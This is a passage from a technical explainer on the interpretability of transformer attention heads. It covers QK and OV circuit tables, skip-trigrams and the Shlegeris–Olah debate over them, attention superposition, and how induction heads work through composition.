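Both calculations give the same logits, but the second also shows where they come from. The logit of 2.5 for "a" is the sum of 1 from the bigram "b a" and 1.5 from the head's attention to the earlier "a". The model gives "a" a probability of 88% with the head, compared with about 67% without it.

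We can use the frozen pattern to predict logits for other texts of the same length. If c replaces a at the first position and the pattern stays fixed, the logits become (2.5, 2, -4.5). The real model would compute a new score for c, so it would usually attend to the first position by a different amount.

### Reading the large entries

In a real model, a head that attends from the present token B to an earlier token A changes the probability that some token C comes next. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A ... B C" a skip-trigram. To find a head's skip-trigrams, they fix a source token A and look for the largest entries in its column of each table. In the QK circuit, the largest entries show the present tokens from which the head attends most strongly to A. In the OV circuit, they show the tokens whose logits rise most when the head attends to A.

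*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* reproduces one of their examples, in which the source token is "perfect". The present tokens with the largest entries are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and the outputs are "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". So once "perfect" has appeared in a text, the head makes the model more likely to follow "looks" with "perfect" or "super".

The QK scores in a list like this are hard to compare because each belongs to a different present token, and softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores of one present token. An entry of 5 for "looks" and an entry of 3 for "is" therefore don't show that "looks" attends to "perfect" more strongly than "is" does. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and see no clearly right way to normalize the scores. OV entries are easier to compare, because within a column they all add to the logits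 of the same prediction.

Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a large part of their capacity to copying, which means raising the probability of the token they attend to and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK circuits restrict this to places where the copied token would be plausible, as "perfect" is after "looks". The researchers regard this copying as a primitive form of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt its predictions to the text it has seen.

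Some entries make sense only to someone who knows how the tokenizer splits text. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of a word, so " Ralph" is a single token. There is no space at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, and "Ralph" without the space is less common, so it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in this case. From "R" they attend back to complete words that could fit, such as " Ralph", and raise the logit of "alph". These heads are in effect copying a name, although the three tokens in the skip-trigram are all different.

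Other quirks of the tokenizer give the model extra information. The tokenizer merges runs of spaces, so a single token can reveal how far a line of code is indented. It also separates a backslash from the text after it, so in a LaTeX document the token after a backslash has to be a command.

Interpreting skip-trigrams can also require knowledge of the world. One runs from "Israel" through "K" to "nes", which is hard to understand without knowing that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the completions.

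### Why "keep" leads to "in bay"

The tables can also explain mistakes. Suppose one head helps with two phrases, "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". When the present token is "in", the head's contribution to the logit of "mind" is the attention from "in" to "keep" multiplied by the OV entry for "keep" and "mind". The other combinations work the same way. With made-up numbers:

```
                            "mind" (OV entry 5)    "bay" (OV entry 3)
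"in" (attention 0.4)               2.0                    1.2
"at" (attention 0.2)               1.0                    0.6
```

The head can't raise the two correct phrases without also raising "in bay" and "at mind". With these numbers, it adds more to "at mind" than to "at bay". Changing the attention won't fix this, because attention scales a whole row and leaves the ratio between "mind" and "bay" unchanged. Attention also can't reverse a sign, since it is never negative.

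Elhage and colleagues describe the head as representing a function of three tokens in factored form, f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) f_2(a, c). They call the resulting unwanted combinations bugs, though the factored form probably benefits the model overall. Their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but they report that such bugs are very common in the expanded weights. They didn't measure how much the bugs increase the model's loss.

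The error is in the head's output and may not appear in the model's prediction, because the direct path can favour "bay" after "at", and a second head can handle one of the phrases. However, *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that the second solution fails when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads. Each head's OV circuit receives only the source token, so it can't distinguish those skip-trigrams. The model may then represent them in superposition, using combinations of heads.

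### Eigenvalues as a sign of copying

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading the entries one by one. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v for which Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, such a vector is a weighted set of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to the set raises the logits of that same set.

Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. One might have positive weights on singular words and negative weights on plural ones. If its eigenvalue is positive, singular words would tend to raise the logits of singular words and lower those of plural words, and plural words would tend to do the opposite.

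A random matrix tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. The OV circuits of an untrained model look similar. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were "significantly copying". This matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

This is good evidence, since such a strong lean towards positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance. But it isn't proof, because eigenvectors needn't be at right angles to each other, and that allows strange cases. The following OV circuit for a two-token vocabulary has eigenvalues 1 and 2:

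```
[ -1  -2 ]
[  3   4 ]
```

Both eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

The test can also give a low reading for a head that copies some of its tokens. In the three-token model, the eigenvalues of the OV circuit are 2, -2 and 0. The diagonal of the table is 2, 2 and -4, so a and b raise their own logits and c lowers its own. If the head attends only to a or b, it copies. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the combination "a minus b", and -2 belongs to "a plus b minus 2c". The third eigenvalue is 0 because c's embedding is the sum of the other two, so the combination "a plus b minus c" is already zero when it reaches the head.

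Eigenvalues can also change when the model's predictions don't. Adding 4 to every entry in c's column shifts all three logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the eigenvalues change from 2, -2 and 0 to 2 and 1 ± 4.8i. One way to remove this ambiguity is to subtract each column's mean before computing the eigenvalues. The original columns in the example already have a mean of zero.

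Elhage and colleagues considered other definitions of copying. One uses the diagonal entries, which tend strongly to be positive in their models. Another measures how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, perhaps treating near-duplicates that differ by a capital letter or a space as the same token. Both definitions concern single tokens, but in somewhat larger models Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose the right pronoun or verb form without copying any particular token.

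A head can do much worse on the stricter test. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and tests a head whose job is to copy the token it attends to. Over the full vocabulary, the head gives the copied token the highest logit for about one in five source tokens. That is far above chance, but lower than one would expect from a head described as a copying head.

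### Working with tables too large to write out

At four bytes per entry, a table of 2.5 billion entries takes up 10 gigabytes, and that is for one circuit of one head. The tables contain far less independent information than their size suggests, because every OV circuit passes through a value vector of typically 64 entries. So we can store it as a product of two thin matrices:

```
W_U W_OV W_E = P R      P = W_U W_O   (50,000 × 64)
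                        R = W_V W_E   (64 × 50,000)
```

The two factors together contain 6.4 million numbers, about 26 megabytes. To find out what a head does when it attends to "keep", we multiply P by a single column of R, without computing the rest of the product. The QK circuit splits in the same way at the query and key vectors.

The factors also make eigenvalues cheap to compute. If PRv = λv, then multiplying both sides by R gives RP(Rv) = λ(Rv). So the small matrix RP has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the large matrix PR, and it is only 64 by 64. For the three-token model, we can take W_U as P and W_OV W_E as R:

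```
R P = W_OV W_E W_U = [  0  -2 ]
                     [ -2   0 ]
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 2 and -2, and the remaining eigenvalue of the larger table is 0.

An analogous swap doesn't preserve the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the three-token model, it would give 2.8 instead of the correct 6.3. The software that Elhage and colleagues wrote for low-rank matrices used this swap to compute the norm, which caused an error in one published diagram of how strongly heads in different layers interact. They later issued a corrected version.

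### Attempts to summarize the tables

The tables are still hard to read even when they are stored efficiently. Elhage and colleagues hoped that some form of matrix decomposition would make them easier to read. Later work has often used singular value decomposition, which Gentile and colleagues used to split the heads of CLIP into pairs of directions. An OV circuit with 64-entry value vectors has rank at most 64, so it needs no more than 64 pairs. Each pair links a weighted set of source tokens to a weighted set of outputs.

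*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its spectral analysis on the full token-to-token tables of small models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead decomposes the QK matrix to explain why a head attends where it does on a given prompt. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, so the paper can trace an attention score back to those parts. The result is easier to use than a table of every token pair, but it is specific to the prompt.

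One can also look for properties that all heads share. A QK matrix splits into a symmetric part, for which swapping the two vectors leaves the score unchanged, and an antisymmetric part, for which swapping them reverses its sign. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 language models and found that in every head, exactly half of the symmetric part's nonzero eigenvalues are negative. An earlier study of GPT-2 by Migliarini had found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of one head's symmetric part were negative, and suggested that these caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour.

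The reason is algebraic and has nothing to do with training. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing when a vector x is scored against itself, so the symmetric part alone determines that score:

```
(W_Q x)·(W_K x) = ¼ |W_Q x + W_K x|²  -  ¼ |W_Q x - W_K x|²
```

When queries and keys have 64 entries, the first term is a sum of 64 squares and the second subtracts 64 more. If these squares are independent, which holds for almost any weights when the stream is at least twice as wide as the head, there are 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. Counting the negative ones therefore doesn't help us work out what a particular head has learned.

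This result doesn't affect the copying test, because the test uses the eigenvalues of the OV circuit itself, which can all be positive. But the same algebra applies to the symmetric part of an OV circuit, so making the tables symmetric before running the test would generally make half the nonzero eigenvalues negative, even in copying heads.

To measure what training does change, O'Desky condenses each QK matrix into a "profile", a point in a three-dimensional simplex that doesn't depend on the scale of the matrix or on rotations of the stream. In 13 of the 14 models, the profiles cluster near those of rank-one matrices. This is surprising because the trained matrices generally have a large effective rank, and O'Desky can only partly explain it. O'Desky also ran a principal component analysis on the eigenvalues of GPT-2's 144 heads, and the main directions of variation correspond closely to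 whether a head's positive or negative eigenvalues tend to be larger. O'Desky suggests this distinction may help classify heads by behaviour, but a profile contains too little information to predict which tokens a head connects.

Other researchers keep the tables but use features instead of tokens for the rows and columns. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* takes features learned by sparse autoencoders and connects them through the attention weights of layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, without running the model. The connections are often somewhat meaningful, and the OV circuits are generally easier to interpret than the QK circuits. A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread applies a similar idea to particular texts. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position.

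*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) takes the opposite view of which circuit is harder to read. It describes the QK circuit as already legible, because one can plot an attention pattern and read it, and the OV circuit as opaque, because the value vector is a dense list of unnamed numbers. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as reading a circuit. A plotted pattern shows where a head attended in one text but not which properties of the tokens produced the scores, and multiplying a value vector by W_O and W_U makes it much easier to interpret.

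The summaries computed from weights alone don't account for how often a model uses a given direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore scales the directions that heads read from and write to by how much real data varies along them, before comparing one head's OV circuit with another's. It finds that two heads involved in attending to the previous token write to quite different subspaces. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also relies on activations, and splits the QK and OV matrices of well-studied heads into components. It then tests, for example, which components of the QK matrix best reconstruct one head's attention from "went" to the preceding "John".

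A single head may be the wrong unit to summarize. Another 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models, with features spread over several heads. It also reports that the number of OV-circuit dimensions a feature uses falls on a continuous spectrum. The researchers had thought a feature might use either one dimension, to encode a skip-trigram, or many, to copy large chunks of information. If a behaviour is spread over several heads, each head's table may contain only a weak trace of it, and a search for the largest entries could miss it.

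## Why the tables do not settle what the model does

The weights in an attention pattern sum to one, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. The tables don't show this. The entry for "the" and "keys" in a QK circuit is a fixed number, but how much the head attends to "keys" also depends on the scores of every other token in the text. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but elsewhere they describe their one-layer model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the weights without running the model.

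In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected to describing a one-layer attention-only model as a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams. He and some other readers had first understood this as a mathematical claim, and he pointed out that the claim is false because such a model can compute things that no set of bigrams and skip-trigrams can. He also argued that even if a particular model computes only bigrams and skip-trigrams, one can't read its skip-trigrams off the weights without knowing what text it receives.

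### Four strings that no sum can predict

In Shlegeris's example there are only four possible texts, and the model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three:

```
A C Q  →  T
A D Q  →  F
B C Q  →  F
B D Q  →  T
```

No single letter helps predict how a text ends. Half the texts with an A end in T, and so do half the texts with a C.

A set of skip-trigrams adds up one effect for each earlier token. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each letter raises the logit of T relative to that of F when the present token is Q, and let q be the contribution of Q itself. The sum gives the right answers only if

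```
a + c + q  >  0      (ACQ gives T)
b + d + q  >  0      (BDQ gives T)
a + d + q  <  0      (ADQ gives F)
b + c + q  <  0      (BCQ gives F)
```

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of effects satisfies every line. Letting the effects depend on position doesn't help, because each letter appears in only one position.

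Longer patterns that include two earlier tokens would solve this task. But softmax mixes the scores of all the tokens in a text, so Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length, some one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary computes something that patterns of that length can't express.

### Two heads that solve the task

A one-layer model needs two heads for this. Shlegeris gave them scores as large as 100,000, but much smaller ones are enough. Suppose that from Q, the first head scores B at 20, C and D at 10, and A and Q at 0. Attending to C adds 5 to the logit of T, attending to D adds 5 to the logit of F, and attending to A, B or Q adds nothing.

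In the text ACQ, C counts for e^10, or about 22,026, against 1 each for A and Q, so it gets nearly all the attention. In BCQ, B counts for e^20, or about 485 million, and C gets almost none:

```
first head's attention    1st letter    2nd letter    Q
ACQ and ADQ                0.00005       0.99991      0.00005
BCQ and BDQ                0.99995       0.00005      0.00000
```

The first head therefore gives the right answer when the text begins with A and does nothing when it begins with B. The second head handles texts that begin with B. It scores A at 20 and B at 0, writes nothing from A, and swaps the effects of C and D. For ACQ, the first head adds 5 to T and the second adds almost nothing, so the model assigns T about 148 times the probability of F. For BCQ, the second head adds 5 to F.

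The entries for C are the same in both texts, and B never affects the logits directly. Someone who looks for large entries in the first head's OV circuit would miss B, although B determines whether the head does anything. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't reveal B's effect either. If we record both patterns on ACQ and then replace A with B, the model still predicts T, which is now wrong.

Shlegeris built this model by hand, but he expected ordinary training to produce such solutions easily. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a similar solution that a two-head model learned in training, on a task that requires attention to several source tokens. Its heads seem to implement nested conditional statements, in which a head attends to one token if it is present and otherwise to the next in order of priority.

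*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* cites Shlegeris to support a similar point. Its models are given three names, such as "John Mary Mary", and must predict the name that appears only once. A trained one-layer model with two heads gets every case right, whereas a model with one head gives each of the two different names a probability of about 50%. The paper assumes that skip-grams can't do this task, but that is true only if a name's effect doesn't depend on its position. If it can, skip-grams can solve the task by adding 1 to the logit of each of the first two names and subtracting 1 from the logit of the third. The task is therefore weaker evidence than the four strings.

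The paper's second head shows how competition for attention can make attention patterns harder to interpret. The head appears to attend to the third name and to whichever of the first two is different. But in a one-layer model, the third name doesn't affect the scores of the first two, so it can only reduce the attention both receive, not change the ratio between them. The apparent pattern must come from averaging over names that the head scores differently.

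### When a parameter counts as understood

Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had put the model into a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". Shlegeris disagrees because he thinks a parameter meets that description only if one can tell what role it plays without learning more about the other parameters or the data. The score of 20 for B fails this test because it makes sense only when compared with the 10 for C and D.

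Shlegeris also describes how this might happen in a language model. Suppose a head looks at nouns in news articles and suggests related nouns. The same nouns can appear in Python code, where the suggestions would be wrong. The head could avoid this by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing from them. Someone reading its skip-trigrams would conclude that it suggests nouns everywhere and miss that the keywords suppress those suggestions in code. He doesn't claim that any real head does this, but he won't rule it out without evidence. He concludes that a model's internals are so closely tied to facts about its data that explanations have to refer to the input distribution.

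Participants in a Redwood research programme informally checked how well skip-trigrams describe real one-layer models. Shlegeris summarized their answer as "somewhat but not excellently" and gave no figures. He also knew of no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

Even a good fit would not establish what the model is doing. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* approximates transformers' predictions with rules based on short sequences of tokens. It calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it finds a suitable rule for each prediction after the fact.

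A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested some behaviours that skip-trigrams probably miss. For example, a tokenizer may split both "can't" and "don't" before the apostrophe, so the present token is the same for both. A head that always attends to the previous token could then tell them apart, more or less regardless of the present token.

### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, who led the Anthropic work that produced the tables, replied in the comments. He welcomed the example and said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realized that the competition could produce behaviour like this.

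He still considers skip-trigrams the right way to think about one-layer models, and compares them to proteins. A protein has some tendency to bind to each of several others, and a stronger binder can block a weaker one. Biologists still use the concept of binding affinity, but keep this blocking in mind. Similarly, a QK entry gives a head's tendency to attend from one token to another, and a stronger skip-trigram can block a weaker one.

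Olah also thought that Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than its authors intended. In the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models", "independent" meant that each head implements its own model, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are independent of each other.

Olah agreed that researchers should use data, much as someone reverse-engineering a program benefits from watching it run. But he cares most about whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on, where an explanation tied to one distribution may fail. In the protein analogy, a list of which proteins block which others in practice is simpler than a list of every binding affinity, but only the full list lets someone predict what happens when an unusual mixture of proteins comes together. Someone who has the full list and knows which proteins will be present can also derive the simpler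 one.

He also thinks data helps separate a head's useful behavior from its quirks. The "keep ... in bay" error is as much a part of the head's mechanism as "keep ... in mind", and we can tell that the first is a bug only because we know English.

His main worry is about studying models on narrow distributions. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. These explanations failed when he returned to the full training distribution, because the components he had identified also did other things, often as their main function. He suspects that superposition was the cause. He has similar doubts about much of the work on causal scrubbing. To study a narrow task, he might prefer to train a toy model on it, since an explanation of the toy model is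 more likely to be true of that model.

### What a score means

Shlegeris's proof is correct, and the reply doesn't dispute it. A one-layer attention-only model isn't a sum of skip-trigrams, so "ensemble" is a misleading word for what it computes. Olah's analogy explains why this objection doesn't invalidate the tables. The QK and OV circuits of the two heads above, together with the softmax, reproduce all four answers exactly. Nothing is missing from the tables, but their entries can't be interpreted one at a time.

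Two entries together do have a fixed meaning. If the head scores B at 20 and C at 10 when the present token is Q, it attends to B about 22,000 times as much as to C in every text that contains both. No other token can change that ratio, and we can know it without data. (In a real model, position also affects the scores.) So the smallest part of a QK circuit that has its own meaning is the difference between two scores for the same present token. This gives the weights less meaning than Elhage and colleagues claimed for each parameter, but more than Shlegeris's criterion suggests.

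To find out why the model predicted a certain word, one can therefore still look up the entries for the tokens in the text, as long as one includes the scores of tokens that seem to have no effect. It is much harder to say what a head does in general, because that depends on which tokens appear together, and there are far too many combinations to check. Shlegeris is right that a general description requires data, or at least some restriction on the inputs.

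Olah's arithmetic study doesn't count against Shlegeris's request for explanations that refer to the input distribution. The study, which Olah calls a very casual investigation, shows that an explanation can fail when its author looks at too little of what a model does. The explanations Shlegeris asked for can cover the whole distribution. Olah and Shlegeris disagree more about inputs that training never covered. The full tables would at least contain a backdoor that ordinary text never triggers.

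Anthropic's later work has also relied on examples. Attribution graphs, for instance, explain why a model behaved as it did on a single example. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that the main reason for studying these graphs was to avoid interference weights, which are connections produced by superposition, like the one to "utions". They now consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a model more broadly.

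### Attention heads that imitate neurons

Competition for attention can also reproduce MLP neurons, which Elhage and colleagues left out. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a single attention head can implement one MLP neuron with the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input z by σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^-z), a number between 0 and 1.

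Their construction adds one extra "bias" token to the text and restricts each position to attending only to itself and to that token. Suppose the neuron's input weights give the value z at some position, and its output weights form the vector w. The head scores its own position at 0 and the bias token at −z:

```
attention to itself:             1 / (1 + e^-z)  =  σ(z)
written per unit of attention:   z w from itself, 0 from the bias token
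output:                          σ(z) z w  =  SiLU(z) w
```

When z is 2, the head puts 0.88 of its attention on its own position and writes 1.76 w. When z is −2, the bias token takes most of the attention and the head writes only −0.24 w. Like the first head in the four-string example, it turns off by attending to a token from which it writes nothing. Rescaled versions of SiLU come within about 0.02 of GeLU everywhere and can be made as close to ReLU as one likes, so the result also holds approximately for the usual MLP layers.

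Huben and Morris hope that converting MLP layers into attention heads will let researchers study them with methods that work on attention heads. They see scale as the main difficulty. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and converting its MLP would add 49,152 more. GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but after conversion they would have about 500 times as many heads.

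Scale doesn't seem to be the only difficulty. Path expansion makes attention layers easy to handle by holding the attention pattern fixed, which sets aside how the pattern arises. In a converted neuron, the pattern is σ(z), so fixing it removes the part that makes the neuron hard to explain. The OV circuit then contains the neuron's input and output weights, which were already readable before the conversion.

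The proof is more informative about attention than about MLPs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer is mostly a generalized linear model, like a regression. But with enough heads and the right restrictions on where they attend, an attention layer can implement an entire MLP layer, which can compute much more than a generalized linear model. Huben and Morris construct these heads by hand and don't show that training produces them. Their restriction on attention is also unusual. It can be built into the weights instead, but this requires extra dimensions in the residual stream and, by their estimate for GPT-2, weights with values above a billion.

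The newer *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) also converts MLPs into multi-head transformers, but the heads perform only the linear maps, and the activation function remains a separate step.

### Features spread over several heads

The tables can also mislead because of attention superposition, in which several heads share a task. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on skip-trigrams that share a source token but need different outputs depending on the present token. A single OV circuit can't distinguish these skip-trigrams, and when they outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

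A made-up case shows how two heads can manage three outputs. Let the source token have these OV entries:

```
                  X      Y      Z
first head       10     20     30
second head     -10    -40    -90
```

Suppose the present token can be any of three tokens, which should lead to X, Y and Z respectively. The first head always puts 0.6 of its attention on the source, while the second head puts a varying amount there. Both heads put the rest of their attention on tokens from which they write nothing.

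```
correct     second head's     combined effect on the logits
output      attention           X      Y      Z
X             0.30             3.0    0.0   -9.0
Y             0.15             4.5    6.0    4.5
Z             0.10             5.0    8.0    9.0
```

The correct output gets the highest logit each time. But someone who studied each head alone would conclude that the first promotes Z and the second only suppresses all three outputs. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan likewise warn against studying a single head in isolation.

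It is less clear whether their models showed superposition. A commenter on *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that a model may be using an exact algorithm that its investigators haven't understood, as the two heads above do. The commenter speculates that the researchers went wrong by still thinking of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the researchers themselves came to think their example was "not quite attention head superposition".

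A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) starts with five known attention features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and learns how to combine them into two heads. The features formed a regular geometric arrangement, much as ordinary features do in superposition, but mainly when the OV circuits were sparse. The two heads didn't compute their own attention patterns by softmax, so this model can't show how competition affects the arrangement.

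Trained softmax models also use the same heads for more than one task when there are too few for each task to have its own. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained models to solve two regression tasks at once. With four heads, a separate pair handled each task, but with three, all of them contributed to both.

In real language models, the evidence comes from learned replacements for attention layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained layers to reproduce the output of the original attention layers using thousands of simple heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In each layer of the small model Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replaced the original 12, with only 64 active at any token. About a quarter of the new heads corresponded to behaviour spread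 over several original heads. For example, one new head predicts "you" after a phrase that has already appeared in the text, a behaviour split almost equally between two original heads.

The same method produced a detailed account of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. For the prompt "36+62=", three of the new heads carry information about the first number to the end of the text. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. But the replacement layers only approximate the originals, so this account describes the model only to the extent that the approximation follows the same steps.

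In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ran a more direct test on an 18-layer model. They trained one replacement layer in which each feature could use its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and another in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. They also found that representing two layers' heads together took about half as many active features as representing each layer separately, so a single layer may also be too small a unit of analysis.

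Most of these methods take the original attention patterns as given. Jermyn and colleagues think the main remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the options, and they write that all the interesting logic is in that choice.

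## Tracing attention heads that feed other heads

In a one-layer model, a head's attention scores depend only on the tokens and their positions. In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that already includes the outputs of the first-layer heads. A second-layer head can therefore attend to a token because of the token before it, which no head in a one-layer model can do. Elhage and colleagues extended path expansion to two-layer attention-only models and used it to explain the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

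### Multiplying out two layers

The second layer adds one more factor to the product. Write h1 for a head in the first layer and h2 for a head in the second:

```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

Multiplying out the brackets gives

```
T =  Id ⊗ W_U W_E                                          direct path
  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)                            one head, from either layer
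  +  Σ_h2 Σ_h1 (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)     one head from each layer
```

Only the last line is new. It has a term for each pair of heads, one from each layer, and the rule for ⊗ multiplies their two attention patterns together and their two OV matrices together. The 169 paths through two layers of 12 heads therefore consist of 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths.

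This sum takes the attention patterns as given. To see where the second layer's patterns come from, we have to expand the scores too. Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, and let o_i be the sum of everything the first layer's heads add there. Leaving out position vectors and the constant, a second-layer head at position i gives position j the score

```
(e_i + o_i)^T W_QK (e_j + o_j)
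   =  e_i^T W_QK e_j      tokens only
   +  o_i^T W_QK e_j      Q-composition
   +  e_i^T W_QK o_j      K-composition
   +  o_i^T W_QK o_j      both
```

Since o_i and o_j are each a sum over 12 heads, every second-layer head has 13 × 13 = 169 score terms of its own. Each of them still contains a table of tokens against tokens. For a single first-layer head, the K-composition term is

```
Σ_k A^h1_jk · t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E) t_k
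```

The table in brackets shows how strongly the current token matches a token that the first head has moved to position j.

### Three kinds of composition

Composition means one head reads what an earlier head wrote. The later head can do so through its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition).

V-composition produces the pairs of heads in the logit expansion. If a second-layer head puts 0.5 of its attention on position j, and a first-layer head at j puts 0.8 of its attention on position k, together they move information from k through j with a weight of 0.4. Adding up all such routes gives the product A^h2 A^h1, whose weights are positive and sum to one for each position. The pair also has its own OV matrix, W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, so it behaves like one more head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

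Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see ordinary heads that attend one token back but not ones that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this. They also expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because an ordinary head, with a whole attention pattern and 64 dimensions, is unwieldy for small tasks such as passing on whether a text is in the first or third person.

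In Q- and K-composition, the first head's output changes where the second head attends. It changes the second head's scores, which then go through softmax, so it ends up inside an exponent and never becomes a separate term in the logits. These kinds of composition therefore don't produce a virtual head. If we freeze the attention patterns, we can't see this influence, although it may be the reason the patterns are useful.

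### When there are too many paths to read

The expansion stays exact at any depth if we ignore normalization, but the number of terms grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its attention layers alone would give 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, terms. Only 144 of these pass through exactly one head, and more than three-quarters pass through 11 or 12. The attention scores have even more terms, because each score multiplies two sums. In the last layer, each of those sums has 13^11 terms, so each head has about 3.2 × 10^24 score terms.

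For a one-layer model, writing out the sum came close to explaining the model, because someone could look up any prediction in 25 tables. Nobody can look up predictions this way in a sum of 23 trillion terms, and it isn't clear that we learn more from that sum than from the product it came from. With more layers, the expansion is better seen as a list of everything that could matter. It becomes an explanation only with evidence that a few of the terms produce most of the model's output and that the rest can be ignored.

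### How an induction head works

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, much of the interest lies in one type of score term. Take the text "x y z w x", where the model should predict y because y followed x the last time:

```
position                              1    2    3    4    5
token                                 x    y    z    w    x
token copied from one position back   -    x    y    z    w
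score from position 5 (made up)       0    8    0    0    0
```

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token at every position and adds a transformed copy of it to the stream. At position 2, the stream now contains the embedding of y and a copy of x.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes a key at each position. Its W_K reads the copy, so the key at position 2 represents x. All the keys have in effect shifted one position along.
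3. At position 5, the induction head computes its query from the present token, x. The table W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E has its large entries where the two tokens are the same, so the query matches the key at position 2. With the scores above, the head puts 99.9% of its attention there.
4. The head's value at position 2 comes from the embedding of y. Its OV circuit is a copying circuit, so it raises the logit of y.

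Without the shift in the keys, each key would represent the token at its own position, so the query would match the earlier x and the head would predict another x. When the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

An induction head uses information about how the current token appeared earlier in the same text, so it depends much less on learned patterns of which words follow which than the copying heads in one-layer models do.

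Other models use variations on this. If a model adds position vectors to the stream itself, it can also use a second algorithm that works by arithmetic on positions. Models that fill in masked words can't use the token at the position they must predict as the query, because it is only a mask token. *Induction in Both Directions* finds that a first-layer head in these models copies a neighbouring token to the mask as well as to the earlier position. The induction head then compares the two copies, so it uses Q-composition and K-composition together.

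### The evidence for the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition by measuring how much of one head's output another head reads. For K-composition, the score is

```
‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)
```

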